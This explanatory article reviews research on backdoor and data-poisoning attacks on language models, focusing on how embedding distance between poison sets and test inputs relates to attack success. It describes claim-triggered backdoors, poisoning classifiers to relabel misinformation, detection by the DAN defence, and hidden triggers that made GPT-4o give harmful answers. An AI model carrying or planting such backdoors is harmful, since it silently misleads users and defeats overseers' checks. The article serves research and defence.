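# How the similarity between poisoned training data and deployment inputs affects backdoor attacks on language models

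## What is a backdoor attack, and how can test inputs differ from the poisoned data?

A backdoor attack sabotages a machine-learning model through its training. The model learns to behave normally on ordinary inputs but to produce an output chosen by the attacker whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Usually the attacker only plants examples in data that someone else will use to train the model. This is feasible because developers take training text from public datasets, hired annotators and users' conversations. The idea came to language models from image recognition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces it to a 2017 experiment in which researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs to make a classifier misread them.

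The poisoned examples are a small, specific sample of text, and the trained model will receive many other kinds. The hidden rule may not carry over to all of them, since the definition of a backdoor attack doesn't require it to.

### A film-review classifier with a hidden rule

A backdoor attack could target a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. In a common example, repeated in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), the trigger is the rare string "cf". Some reviews in the training data contain "cf", and all of these are labelled negative regardless of what they say about the film. The trained classifier handles normal reviews about as well as it would have without the poisoned data, but it labels a glowing review negative if the review contains "cf".

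The planted reviews are the poison set, and the model that trains on them is the victim model. In the notation of Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, a function $\tau$ puts the trigger into a text $x$, and $y^*$ stands for the planted behaviour. A poison set of $k$ examples is then

$$S = \{(\tau(x_1), y^*), \dots, (\tau(x_k), y^*)\}$$

and the victim model $f_S$ results from training on the clean data and $S$ together.

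The poisoning rate is the poison set's share of the training data. Fifty planted reviews make up 1% of a dataset of 5,000 reviews, but only 0.01% of a dataset of 500,000. Most experiments have kept the rate at 5% or lower, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026). When datasets differ in size, the rate can mislead unless the number of poisoned examples is also given. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needed barely changed.

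### Measuring whether the rule took hold

Clean accuracy is the victim model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For models that write free text, there may be no single right answer, so researchers use another measure of normal performance.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. With $T$ a set of held-out inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in training,

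$$\mathrm{ASR}(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[f_S(\tau(x)) \text{ exhibits } y^*\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it doesn't. If 188 of 200 triggered reviews come back negative, the ASR is 94%.

The ASR depends heavily on which texts are in $T$. If half the test reviews are negative, a classifier that ignores "cf" and gets every review right will still call half of them negative, for an ASR of 50% with no backdoor. A similar effect may explain why an unpoisoned Llama-2 chat model scores 53.66% on triggered inputs in the sentiment task of *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on text-generating models. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) avoids the problem by counting only test texts whose true label differs from the target.

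That doesn't remove every accidental success. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran test sets containing triggers through classifiers trained only on clean data. One trigger was a poetic style, which a program applied to each sentence. On a standard sentiment dataset, a clean classifier built on the language model BERT gave the target label to 79.45% of the restyled sentences, compared with 93.35% for the poisoned version. With a conventional inserted trigger, the figures were 8.92% and 100%. Shen and colleagues recommend subtracting the clean classifier's rate from the poisoned classifier's, which leaves about 14 percentage points for the style attack and 91 for the inserted trigger. They found that some restyled sentences no longer resembled the training data, and that restyling had changed the true sentiment of others.

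The subtraction matters even more when test inputs come from a new source. A classifier tends to make more ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar text, and some of those mistakes will match the target label by chance. Raw ASR counts them together with the errors the backdoor causes.

False activation is the opposite error, in which the planted behaviour appears on an input that was not meant to trigger it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measures it separately, on 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of them, depending on the model, and two-word combinations on 0.2% to 0.3%. These rates also depend on the choice of inputs. Most general-purpose queries presumably have little to do with the trigger, so a low rate on them does not establish how often the backdoor misfires on inputs that closely resemble the trigger.

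### The trigger and the text around it

Every triggered input in the "cf" example has two parts, the trigger and the surrounding text. The attacker wants the surrounding text to be irrelevant. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* describes the attacker's goal as a model that gives the target label "regardless of the remaining contents in the sample". That a trained model has learned to do this is a hypothesis, and it assumes a fair amount, because the model saw the trigger only in certain texts during training.

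How easily the two parts can be separated depends on the trigger. A literal trigger is a fixed word, phrase or string. A meaning-based trigger is a property of what the text says, such as its topic, an emotion, or a claim, as in *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications* (2024). Das and colleagues make the same distinction between "syntactic" triggers, which consist of specific tokens, and "semantic" ones, and Fendley and colleagues distinguish "concrete" triggers from "meta-triggers". The boundary between the categories is a bit unclear. For example, Fendley and colleagues count a sentence's grammar or style as a meta-trigger, although neither is strictly part of what the sentence says.

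A trigger word like "cf" can be deleted from a review without affecting the rest of the text, but when the trigger is a topic, such as a politician, removing it means rewriting the paragraph. Separating the trigger from the surrounding text is therefore partly a convenience for meaning-based triggers, and changing the surrounding text may also change the trigger.

### Four ways for later inputs to differ

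A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the inputs it receives later. Four kinds matter for backdoors, and the film-review classifier can illustrate each.

| What shifts | Poison set | Later input |
|---|---|---|
| Domain or dataset | Film reviews with "cf" | A restaurant review with "cf" |
| Language | English film reviews with "cf" | A Japanese film review with "cf" |
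| Task or format | Reviews to label, with "cf" | A request to summarise a review, with "cf" |
| Trigger | Film reviews with "cf" | A film review with "CF" or "c.f." |

The word "domain" has no precise definition, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on how language models perform on new data. In practice it means a body of texts with its own topics or style, such as fiction, telephone calls or biomedical articles. Two datasets of film reviews can differ in length, date and method of collection and still be considered the same domain.

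When the task changes, the planted behaviour may no longer make sense. A model writing a summary, for example, has no "negative" label to give. The experimenter has to decide what would count as success, perhaps a summary that presents a good review as a bad one, and an ASR under the new definition isn't strictly comparable with one under the original definition.

When a trigger is based on meaning, test inputs can be worded differently from the poisoned data and still contain the trigger. *GREAT* (2025) uses expressions of anger as triggers and tests its models on angry passages about two topics that were absent from training.

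In real use, these shifts tend to occur together. For example, a restaurant review in Japanese differs from a film review in English in both domain and language, so if ASR dropped between them, we could not tell which difference was responsible.

### Putting a number on resemblance

Labels like "domain" only indicate that two sets of text differ, so researchers commonly use embeddings to measure how much. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model called an encoder produces from a text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions.

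Cosine distance measures how far apart two such arrows point:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0, the distance is 1, and the vectors are at right angles. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a distance of 2, the maximum. Length doesn't affect the distance, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, have a distance of 0.

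A clustering algorithm can use the distances between embeddings to sort a large collection of texts into clusters, groups whose embeddings lie close together. In a collection of requests to a chatbot, one cluster might hold recipes and another programming questions. Researchers can then measure a backdoor's coverage, the share of relevant inputs, or of input clusters, on which it works. Two backdoors with the same average ASR can differ greatly in how many clusters they work on. For example, an ASR of 80% over five equally large clusters could mean 80% in each, or 100% in four and 0% in the fifth.

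Embedding researchers developed the measure for other purposes. In backdoor research, Zhao and colleagues list text similarity among the ways to compare a poisoned text with its clean original, to check how noticeable the change is. Using it to compare a whole poison set with the texts a model receives later has two limitations. The encoder is normally a separate model from the victim, so texts with similar embeddings may still differ in the features the victim relies on. Also, a short string such as "cf" probably changes the embedding of a long review very little. Embedding distance therefore mostly reflects the surrounding text when the trigger is literal, but reflects both the trigger and the surrounding text when the trigger is based on meaning.

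### Why the usual test cannot detect the effect of shift

In the standard procedure Muhamed and colleagues describe, researchers draw the poison set at random from the training data, train the model, and compute the ASR on held-out triggered inputs. The held-out inputs generally come from the same dataset. For example, Li and colleagues sample 500 training and 200 test instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with model answers, for two of their four tasks. In their notation, Fendley and colleagues define the poisoned training and test examples as subsets of a single original dataset.

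Random splitting helps check that the model has learned something beyond the individual examples it trained on. But it also makes the test texts resemble the poison set about as closely as the dataset allows. Because this similarity barely varies, the experiment can't show how it affects the attack.

Two victim models can fit the same poison set perfectly but learn different rules. One might learn "if the text contains 'cf', answer negative", and the other "if the text is a film review and contains 'cf', answer negative". Both would have an ASR of 100% on held-out film reviews. On restaurant reviews, the first would still have an ASR of 100%, but the second's would be no higher than a clean model's. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is inserted into text $x$. The usual ASR estimates the average of $s(x)$ over one dataset, so it does not depend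 on $s(x)$ for texts outside that dataset.

Hupkes and colleagues recount that language models reached or exceeded human-level scores on random train-test splits, while other studies found that similar models failed when the genre, domain or topic of the test data changed. In *Lilith*, a paper on image classifiers, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) object that backdoor tests which reuse the training trigger mainly measure activation by that exact trigger.

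A broad dataset partly reduces the problem. Alpaca covers many subjects, so a random poison set drawn from it does too, and an experimenter could compare results across clusters. Most papers report only a single average, which doesn't show how results differ between clusters.

Some papers report "generalization" tests, but the word can mean either repeating the attack in a new setting or testing an already backdoored model on different inputs. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) does the first. It starts with Chinese counselling dialogues, then repeats the attack on an English corpus with 137 newly poisoned English dialogues and an English trigger. This shows that the method works again in a new setting, although the language and corpus change together, as the paper acknowledges. It cannot show whether a model backdoored with Chinese data would respond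 to English input. Testing that requires keeping the trained model fixed, changing only the input text, and running the same triggered text through a clean model for comparison.

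## What did the study linking embedding distance to attack success find?

Minkyoo Song and four colleagues at KAIST in South Korea made the most direct measurement so far of how embedding distance relates to backdoor success. In *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications*, they attacked classifiers of short news and political posts. The attacks worked better when test sentences lay closer to the poisoned training sentences, with a correlation of −0.91 between distance and attack success rate (ASR). The results are the same in the version released in September 2024 and the one published in April 2025.

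The correlation is strong, but it comes from comparing separate attacks. Song and colleagues tested each model only on sentences from the group they had poisoned, so they mostly measured how much easier it is to attack a group of similar sentences than a more varied group. They did not test how the success of a single backdoor changes as texts become less similar to the poisoned set.

### Claims as triggers

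Song and colleagues assume an attacker who trains a classifier, uploads it to a public repository such as Hugging Face, and waits for other people to run it on their own texts. This attacker can't insert a trigger like "cf" into the input, so the trigger has to be something that those texts already contain.

The study used claims as triggers, defining a claim as "a statement or assertion regarding named entities" that evidence or reasoning could confirm or refute. For example, a model with this kind of backdoor might label posts as real news if they repeat one particular falsehood about a vaccine, and judge all other posts normally.

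The attacker in this scenario controls the whole training process. Someone who can only slip examples into another developer's data has much less power, so the results are indirect evidence about that more common threat.

The researchers extracted the claims with existing language software that picks out the names and numbers in a sentence, writes a question that each one answers, and turns each question and answer into a statement. For example, one post reports that Oxford University's Covid-19 vaccine was a success and that 72 people were cured. The software extracted the claims that Oxford created the vaccine and that the vaccine cured 72 people. Because one sentence can contain several claims, it can belong to several groups.

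### Sorting the claims into clusters

The study then embedded each claim with Sentence-BERT. BERT does not produce a separate embedding for a whole sentence, so Reimers and Gurevych, in *Sentence-BERT* (2019), trained it further to give useful ones. The study grouped the embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters where many points lie close together and leaves isolated points out. DBSCAN does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

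With the paper's settings, a cluster needed a dense core of about ten claims. Rare claims never became targets, so the study covers only claims that many posts repeat.

The clusters vary a lot in breadth. Among the examples that Song and colleagues print, one cluster contains 12 distinct sentences about a coronavirus vaccine from the company Roche, at least two of which are nearly word-for-word copies. Another contains 1,824 sentences about Hurricane Matthew, on subjects from the damage in Haiti to shelters that accept pets. A third has 24 sentences by Republicans, with complaints about President Biden's energy policy.

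### Data and models

The main experiments used three datasets, each with two labels. The last column of the table shows the number of test sentences divided by the number of target clusters.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Target clusters | Test sentences in those clusters | Average per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake News | 10,663 | Fake or real | 54 | 287 | 5.3 |
| Misinformation | 52,013 | Misinformation or not | 66 | 818 | 12.4 |
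| Political | 39,994 | Democrat or Republican | 47 | 157 | 3.3 |

These datasets cover a narrow range of text. The Fake News posts come from *Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), which collected only English texts about COVID-19. Its real news consists of tweets from 14 official or verified sources, such as the World Health Organization, and its fake news comes from fact-checking sites and social media. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 93% at telling the two apart, so real and fake posts already differ considerably in vocabulary. The Misinformation and Political datasets also consist of tweets, and the average text in each of the three is only about 25 to 33 words long.

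Every sentence in a target cluster had the same true label, such as "fake", which Song and colleagues reversed for training. They split both the target cluster and the remaining data 6:2:2 into training, validation and test sets, so they tested each attack on a held-out fifth of the cluster that supplied the poison set.

On average, the poison set had about 17 distinct sentences for Fake News, 38 for Misinformation and 11 for Political. The researchers repeated each sentence 10 or 15 times, depending on the model, because such a small set had little influence without repetition.

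The victim models were the smallest standard versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, with a little over 100 million parameters each. All three are smaller than the smallest model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues. The researchers trained a separate victim model for every target cluster, for a total of 167 attacks per model type.

### Training the model to group sentences by claim

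Training had two stages. The first rearranged the model's own embeddings so that sentences with similar claims lay close together. For two sentences $i$ and $j$ from one cluster and a sentence $k$ from outside it, the training penalty was

$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(e_i, e_j) - d(e_i, e_k) + m\bigr)$$

where $e$ stands for a sentence's embedding, $d$ is cosine distance and $m$ is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears once the outsider is farther from $i$ than $j$ is, by at least $m$. A smaller penalty pulled each sentence toward the claims it contained.

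In the second stage, the model learned to classify sentences, using correct labels for most of them and reversed labels for those in the target cluster. It also learned to recognise whether a sentence belonged to that cluster.

The attack manipulates the same kind of quantity as the embedding distance that the researchers later relate to its success. This makes the correlation harder to interpret and also gives defenders something to detect.

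### How often the attacks worked

Song and colleagues calculated each ASR below over the test sentences from all of a dataset's target clusters.

| Dataset | Victim model | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake News | BERT | 97.04% | 96.27% | 88.50% |
| Fake News | GPT-2 | 96.01% | 95.33% | 89.90% |
| Fake News | RoBERTa | 97.32% | 97.01% | 90.24% |
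| Misinformation | BERT | 96.39% | 96.22% | 83.99% |
| Misinformation | GPT-2 | 96.17% | 95.76% | 88.63% |
| Misinformation | RoBERTa | 96.16% | 96.05% | 90.34% |
| Political | BERT | 86.68% | 86.63% | 83.65% |
| Political | GPT-2 | 82.90% | 83.53% | 85.53% |
| Political | RoBERTa | 87.28% | 87.02% | 85.53% |

The researchers also calculated the ASR for each label separately and averaged the two, which gave averages of 83% to 90%. On a fourth dataset, made up of news articles with four topic labels, the ASR for BERT was 82.26% across 60 clusters.

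The paper doesn't report how an unpoisoned model performs on the target sentences, so a reader can only estimate how many of these successes were ordinary errors. If an unpoisoned BERT made errors on those sentences at its overall rate, it would mislabel about 3% of them on Fake News and 13% on Political. The backdoor would then account for roughly 70 of the 84 percentage points of attack success on Political.

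On the largest cluster in each dataset, the attack on BERT changed the label of 30 out of 30 Fake News sentences, 305 out of 364 Misinformation sentences and 15 out of 16 Political sentences. The Misinformation cluster is about Hurricane Matthew and contains 44% of that dataset's target sentences. The other 65 clusters average only seven test sentences each. Their combined attack success rate is about 84%, almost the same as the hurricane cluster's, so the hurricane cluster does not distort the overall rate.

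For comparison, Song and colleagues ran an older attack on the same three clusters. It targets a single sentence, and they chose the one at the centre of each cluster. The attack changed the labels of 14, 19 and 0 sentences. In the hurricane cluster its coverage was 5%, compared with 84% for the attack that used the whole range of training sentences. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the breadth of the poison set alone.

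### The correlation with distance

For their analysis of distance, Song and colleagues plotted one point for each target cluster. The horizontal position is the average cosine distance between the cluster's training and test sentences. If cluster $C$ has training sentences $P_C$ and test sentences $T_C$, the natural way to write this is

$$D_C = \frac{1}{|P_C|\,|T_C|}\sum_{p \in P_C}\sum_{t \in T_C} d(e_p, e_t)$$

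The vertical position, $A_C$, is the ASR on $T_C$ for the victim model poisoned with $P_C$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely such points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_C (D_C - \bar D)(A_C - \bar A)}{\sqrt{\sum_C (D_C - \bar D)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_C (A_C - \bar A)^2}}$$

Here $\bar D$ and $\bar A$ are averages over the clusters. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. The reported value is −0.91, and its square is 0.83, so a straight line based on distance alone would account for about 83% of the variance in ASR between clusters.

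The researchers also report that clusters with an average distance below 0.4 had an average attack success rate of 0.95. They suggest that an attacker could use 0.4 as a threshold to predict which attacks will succeed after the model is deployed.

The plot has a panel for each of the three main datasets, but Song and colleagues give only one correlation and don't say whether it pools all 167 clusters. They also don't say which of the three victim models the ASRs come from or which encoder produced the sentence embeddings. The instructions on the project's code page, *CGBA*, don't identify the encoder either.

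The meaning of the correlation depends on which encoder produced the distances. It could be Sentence-BERT, which the researchers had already used for the claims. Anyone could then compute the distances before training a model and use them to forecast the attack's success. The encoder could also be the victim model itself, after the stage that pulls sentences with similar claims together. In that case, a small distance between training and test sentences would partly reflect the success of that stage, and nobody could know the distance until most of the attack was complete. The threshold of 0.4 also depends on the encoder, since a different one could give quite different distances for the same sentences.

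### What the points have in common

The test sentences were a random fifth of each cluster, so the average distance between training and test sentences should be about the same as the average distance between any two sentences in the cluster, apart from chance. The horizontal axis therefore mostly measures how tightly packed each cluster is.

The trend has at least two possible explanations. A backdoor may work better on inputs that resemble the poison set, or a model may learn a backdoor better from poisoned sentences that resemble one another. In the second case, a poison set of dissimilar sentences would produce a weak backdoor on any test input. Both explanations could be true, but the plot can't distinguish them because the two kinds of similarity rise and fall together. An experiment that kept one poisoned model fixed and varied only the test sentences could distinguish them.

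For Fake News, testing each of the 54 victim models on each of the 54 clusters would give 2,916 attack success rates (ASRs). Song and colleagues report on only the 54 cases where the model and the test sentences belong to the same cluster. The other 2,862 would show whether a backdoor also works on neighbouring claims and how quickly its ASR falls with distance.

Even the full grid would not quite answer the question, because each victim model was also trained on the other 53 clusters with their correct labels, which presumably makes the backdoor less likely to spread to them. A topic absent from the training data would better represent the unfamiliar inputs a model receives in deployment.

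Clean accuracy gives a rough idea of what happens outside the target cluster. For BERT on Fake News, the backdoor lowered it by 0.77 percentage points, or about 16 of the 2,100 clean test sentences. The backdoor clearly doesn't spread to most other sentences. But three average target clusters together contain about 16 sentences, so a backdoor could spread to a few neighbouring clusters and barely change clean accuracy.

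The paper has one small demonstration with nearby texts, using four false posts that all mention Donald Trump, two of which are about the supposed Roche vaccine. A model with a claim-based backdoor changed its label only for the two vaccine posts, while a model with a word-based backdoor changed its label for all four. The researchers chose these posts as illustrations, but each comparison does keep the model fixed while the surrounding content changes.

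The word-based attacks, which Song and colleagues built from the most frequent nouns in each target cluster, also show a trade-off between coverage and false activation. With one noun as the trigger, the ASR for BERT on Fake News was 95.47%, higher than for the claim-based attack, but clean accuracy fell from 97.04% to 86.98% because many unrelated posts contained the same noun. Requiring three nouns together brought clean accuracy back up to 96.48% but lowered the ASR to 69.69%.

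### How far to trust the number

Many points in the plot are based on only a few test sentences, so their ASRs are very uncertain. Political clusters average about three test sentences each, and a cluster with exactly three can only have an ASR of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The hurricane cluster has 364 test sentences but still counts as one point.

Random noise of this kind usually weakens a correlation, which makes −0.91 more impressive. However, each cluster's average distance and ASR are calculated from the same few test sentences. If an unusual sentence lands in a three-sentence test set, it raises the average distance, and if the attack fails on it, it also lowers the ASR. Some of the trend could therefore come from differences between individual sentences within a cluster. Such an effect would still be useful to know about, and is arguably closer to what a forecaster needs, but a plot of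 cluster averages can't show how much of the trend it explains.

If the correlation pools the datasets, differences between them could also contribute to it. This is probably a minor problem, because the datasets' overall attack success rates are within about five points of one another for every victim model, so mixing them could produce only a small trend by itself.

The evidence for the 0.4 threshold is weaker, because Song and colleagues chose it by looking at the same points it describes. A threshold chosen that way tends to fit those points better than it fits new data. They could have chosen it using two datasets and tested it on the third, or on the 60 clusters of news articles, which are not in the plot.

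The 0.4 threshold also adds less information than the figure of 0.95 suggests. The attacks succeeded on 84% to 90% of target sentences overall, so always predicting success, regardless of distance, would usually be right. Knowing that a cluster lies below 0.4 raises the expected ASR by perhaps 5 to 11 points. The threshold would be more useful if it helped predict which attacks fail, but the paper doesn't give the figures needed to check this, namely the average ASR above 0.4 and the number of clusters on each side of the threshold.

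Another experiment in the paper bears on whether closeness causes success. Song and colleagues repeated their attacks without the first training stage, using the same texts and labels. The ASR averaged over the two labels was higher with the stage than without it in all nine combinations of dataset and victim model. For GPT-2 on Misinformation, it was 90.47% with the stage and 72.11% without. The ASR over all sentences was higher with the stage in only six of the nine combinations, and lower for all three models on Misinformation. For BERT there, it was 83.99% with the stage and 85.45% without.

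This comparison is better evidence of cause than the correlation, because the researchers changed the training and kept the data constant. It mostly supports the idea that pulling related sentences together helps the backdoor work on new ones. The hurricane cluster may explain the exception, because it is so large and varied that it dominates the sentence-level figure, but the paper doesn't break the comparison down by cluster. It also doesn't report how much the training stage reduced the distance between training and test sentences.

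The choice of clustering algorithm made little difference. The attack success rate for BERT on Fake News was 88.50% with DBSCAN, and 88.64% and 90.71% with two alternatives. All three versions used Sentence-BERT embeddings, so the comparison does not show whether the results depend on the encoder.

### Short texts where the method failed

Song and colleagues report, without figures, that their preliminary attacks failed on SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews. They found that claims did not stand out in such short, loosely structured sentences, so clustering was ineffective.

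The definition of a claim probably explains much of this. A claim must include a named person, place, organisation or similar item, and a sentence that calls a film dull or charming often has none. The researchers chose their main datasets because claims matter to the labels there. Their correlation therefore applies to texts that already fall into recognisable groups, and there is no corresponding measurement for other texts.

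Other backdoor attacks do work on SST-2. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, backdoored BERT on this dataset with six methods, all using inserted words or sentences as triggers. Such triggers do not depend on the surrounding text forming a cluster, so the lack of clusters that stopped the claim-based attack need not stop them.

### Why closeness also exposes the attack

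Chen and colleagues developed a defence called DAN, short for "distance-based anomaly score". It checks each input as it arrives by looking at the victim model's internal embeddings. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and DAN compares the input with a small set of clean texts at every layer. For layer $i$, the distance is

$$M_i(x) = \min_j\,(f_i(x) - c_i^j)^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(f_i(x) - c_i^j)$$

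where $f_i(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$, $c_i^j$ is the average embedding of clean texts with label $j$, and $\Sigma_i$ describes how widely clean texts spread in each direction. A departure in a direction where clean texts hardly vary counts for more than one where they vary a lot. DAN puts the layers on a common scale and takes the largest distance as the input's score.

The DAN defence works because a backdoored model's internal representations of poisoned inputs tend to be separate from those of clean ones. For each of the six attacks on SST-2, Chen and colleagues found at least one layer where a random poisoned text had a more than 99% chance of being farther from the clean data than a random clean text. The layer that separated them best varied between attacks, so DAN checks every layer.

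On Fake News, DAN cut the claim-based attack's ASR on BERT from 88.50% to 32.75%. Song and colleagues had set it to reduce clean accuracy by no more than 3%. On GPT-2, the ASR fell from 89.90% to 58.19%, and they attribute the smaller effect to DAN's design around BERT's embeddings. Two other defences, which alter the input and measure how the prediction changes, lowered the ASR on BERT by less than five points. DAN was much less effective against the one-noun trigger, lowering its ASR only from 95.47% to 83.62%.

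For the attack to succeed, new sentences with the target claim need to have embeddings close to those of the poisoned training sentences, so that the model gives them the same false label. The model also has to keep the target group apart from posts on closely related subjects, which must keep their correct labels. The first training stage helps with both because it shrinks distances within a cluster and enlarges distances to everything outside it. The resulting compact, separate group is easy for the model to recognise, but also easy for DAN to detect.

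These two distances aren't necessarily related. A group of sentences could be tightly packed and still lie in the middle of the clean data, where DAN would have trouble finding it. A modified version of the attack lost only about 18 percentage points to DAN on BERT, so the claims themselves don't determine how exposed an attack is.

If the explanation is right, DAN should detect the largest share of attacks in the tightest clusters, where the attack also works best. Song and colleagues report DAN's effect only for all the Fake News clusters combined, so this prediction remains untested.

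## Why would closeness to the poisoned data make a backdoor work?

Training on poisoned examples links the planted behaviour to the features they share. These include the trigger, but usually also a subject, a format and a style, and the poisoned examples alone don't distinguish the trigger from the other features. A later input activates the behaviour if it has enough of the shared features. On this account, closeness helps because an input that resembles the poisoned examples has more of these features.

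### Features the poisoned examples share

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested one backdoored model on two kinds of content, using images rather than text. They took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned images of digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and labelled 7. The training data also contained unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with correct labels. Afterwards, adding the patch to a new digit from 0 to 4 almost always made the network answer 7, but adding it to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 did so only 9.8% of the time.

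In the poisoned images, the patch and the digit shapes predicted the label 7 equally well, so training didn't push the network to rely on the patch alone. When the researchers added 9,000 unpatched digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels, the shapes stopped predicting 7, and the rate on the other digits rose to 60.5%. Part of the original gap may have arisen because the network was also learning the correct labels for 5, 6, 8 and 9.

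Shared features can even act as a trigger that nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the data, all contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were harmful when the prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Neither prompt has anything to do with recipes, so a connection to the sea is almost the only thing they share with the poisoned examples.

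In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the prompts and the harmful training data shared a format. The harmful data, again 20% of the total, was insecure code. When prompts asked for the answer to be formatted as a Python string, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were harmful. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4%. Partial overlap seems to produce a partial effect, although they did not measure how much each prompt overlapped with the training data.

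### A toy model

A toy model makes the prediction about distance more precise. It is an illustration with convenient numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a real language model. Suppose that the planted behaviour appears whenever this score is above zero:

$$\text{score} = a\,t + b\,s - 2$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the input contains a literal trigger and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the input's similarity to the poison set, from 0 to 1. The weights $a$ and $b$ represent how strongly training has tied the behaviour to the literal trigger and to similarity, respectively. A meaning-based trigger has no separate string, so it contributes only through $s$.

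| Kind of trigger | $a$ | $b$ | Similarity | Score | Behaviour appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive literal trigger | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.45 | Yes |
| Distinctive literal trigger | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Meaning-based trigger | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Meaning-based trigger | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | −1.7 | No |

Distance from the poisoned data should therefore matter little for a distinctive literal trigger but a great deal for a meaning-based one, where the backdoor behaviour should stop once similarity falls to about 0.67. Song and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.91 using a meaning-based trigger, which is consistent with the prediction for that type but doesn't test the prediction for literal triggers.

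The two backdoors also differ in how often they fire by mistake. The literal backdoor in the table scores at most −1.5 without its string, so it never does. The meaning-based one fires on any text with a similarity above 0.67, including texts the attacker never intended to affect.

Many real backdoors probably lie between these extremes. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$, neither the trigger string nor perfect similarity is enough by itself, and an input containing the string needs a similarity above 0.5. This is roughly the rule "if the text is a film review and contains 'cf', answer negative". Distance from the poisoned data can therefore matter even when the trigger is a literal string, depending on the weights the model has learned.

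### How clean data changes the weights

Clean data strongly influences those weights. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue sequences of numbers for users called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from such unrelated output if it starts from the same parameters as the model that wrote the output.

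A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users, without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The effect disappeared when they either removed the names from the training data or replaced all the clean lists with general instruction data.

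Their explanation uses ridge regression, a method that fits a weight to each feature while penalising large weights. The poisoned examples always contain both the number task and the name, so the data can't separate the two. The penalty favours the task, because it is a much larger feature than a single name and needs only a small weight to account for the trait. Clean examples of the same task rule that out, and the weight moves to the name. The share of the trait that the model then shows on ordinary prompts containing the trigger is

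$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{w}{n_p} + \dfrac{w}{u + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $u$ and $w$ represent how strongly the penalty holds down the weights on the task and the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, $u = 50$ and $w = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give $R \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean lists gives 0.76, while the same amount of unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

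The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but it omits factors that clearly matter. A different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples, but never learned it when trained with a simpler algorithm. The language experiments also cover only two small models and mostly use an unusual kind of poisoned data.

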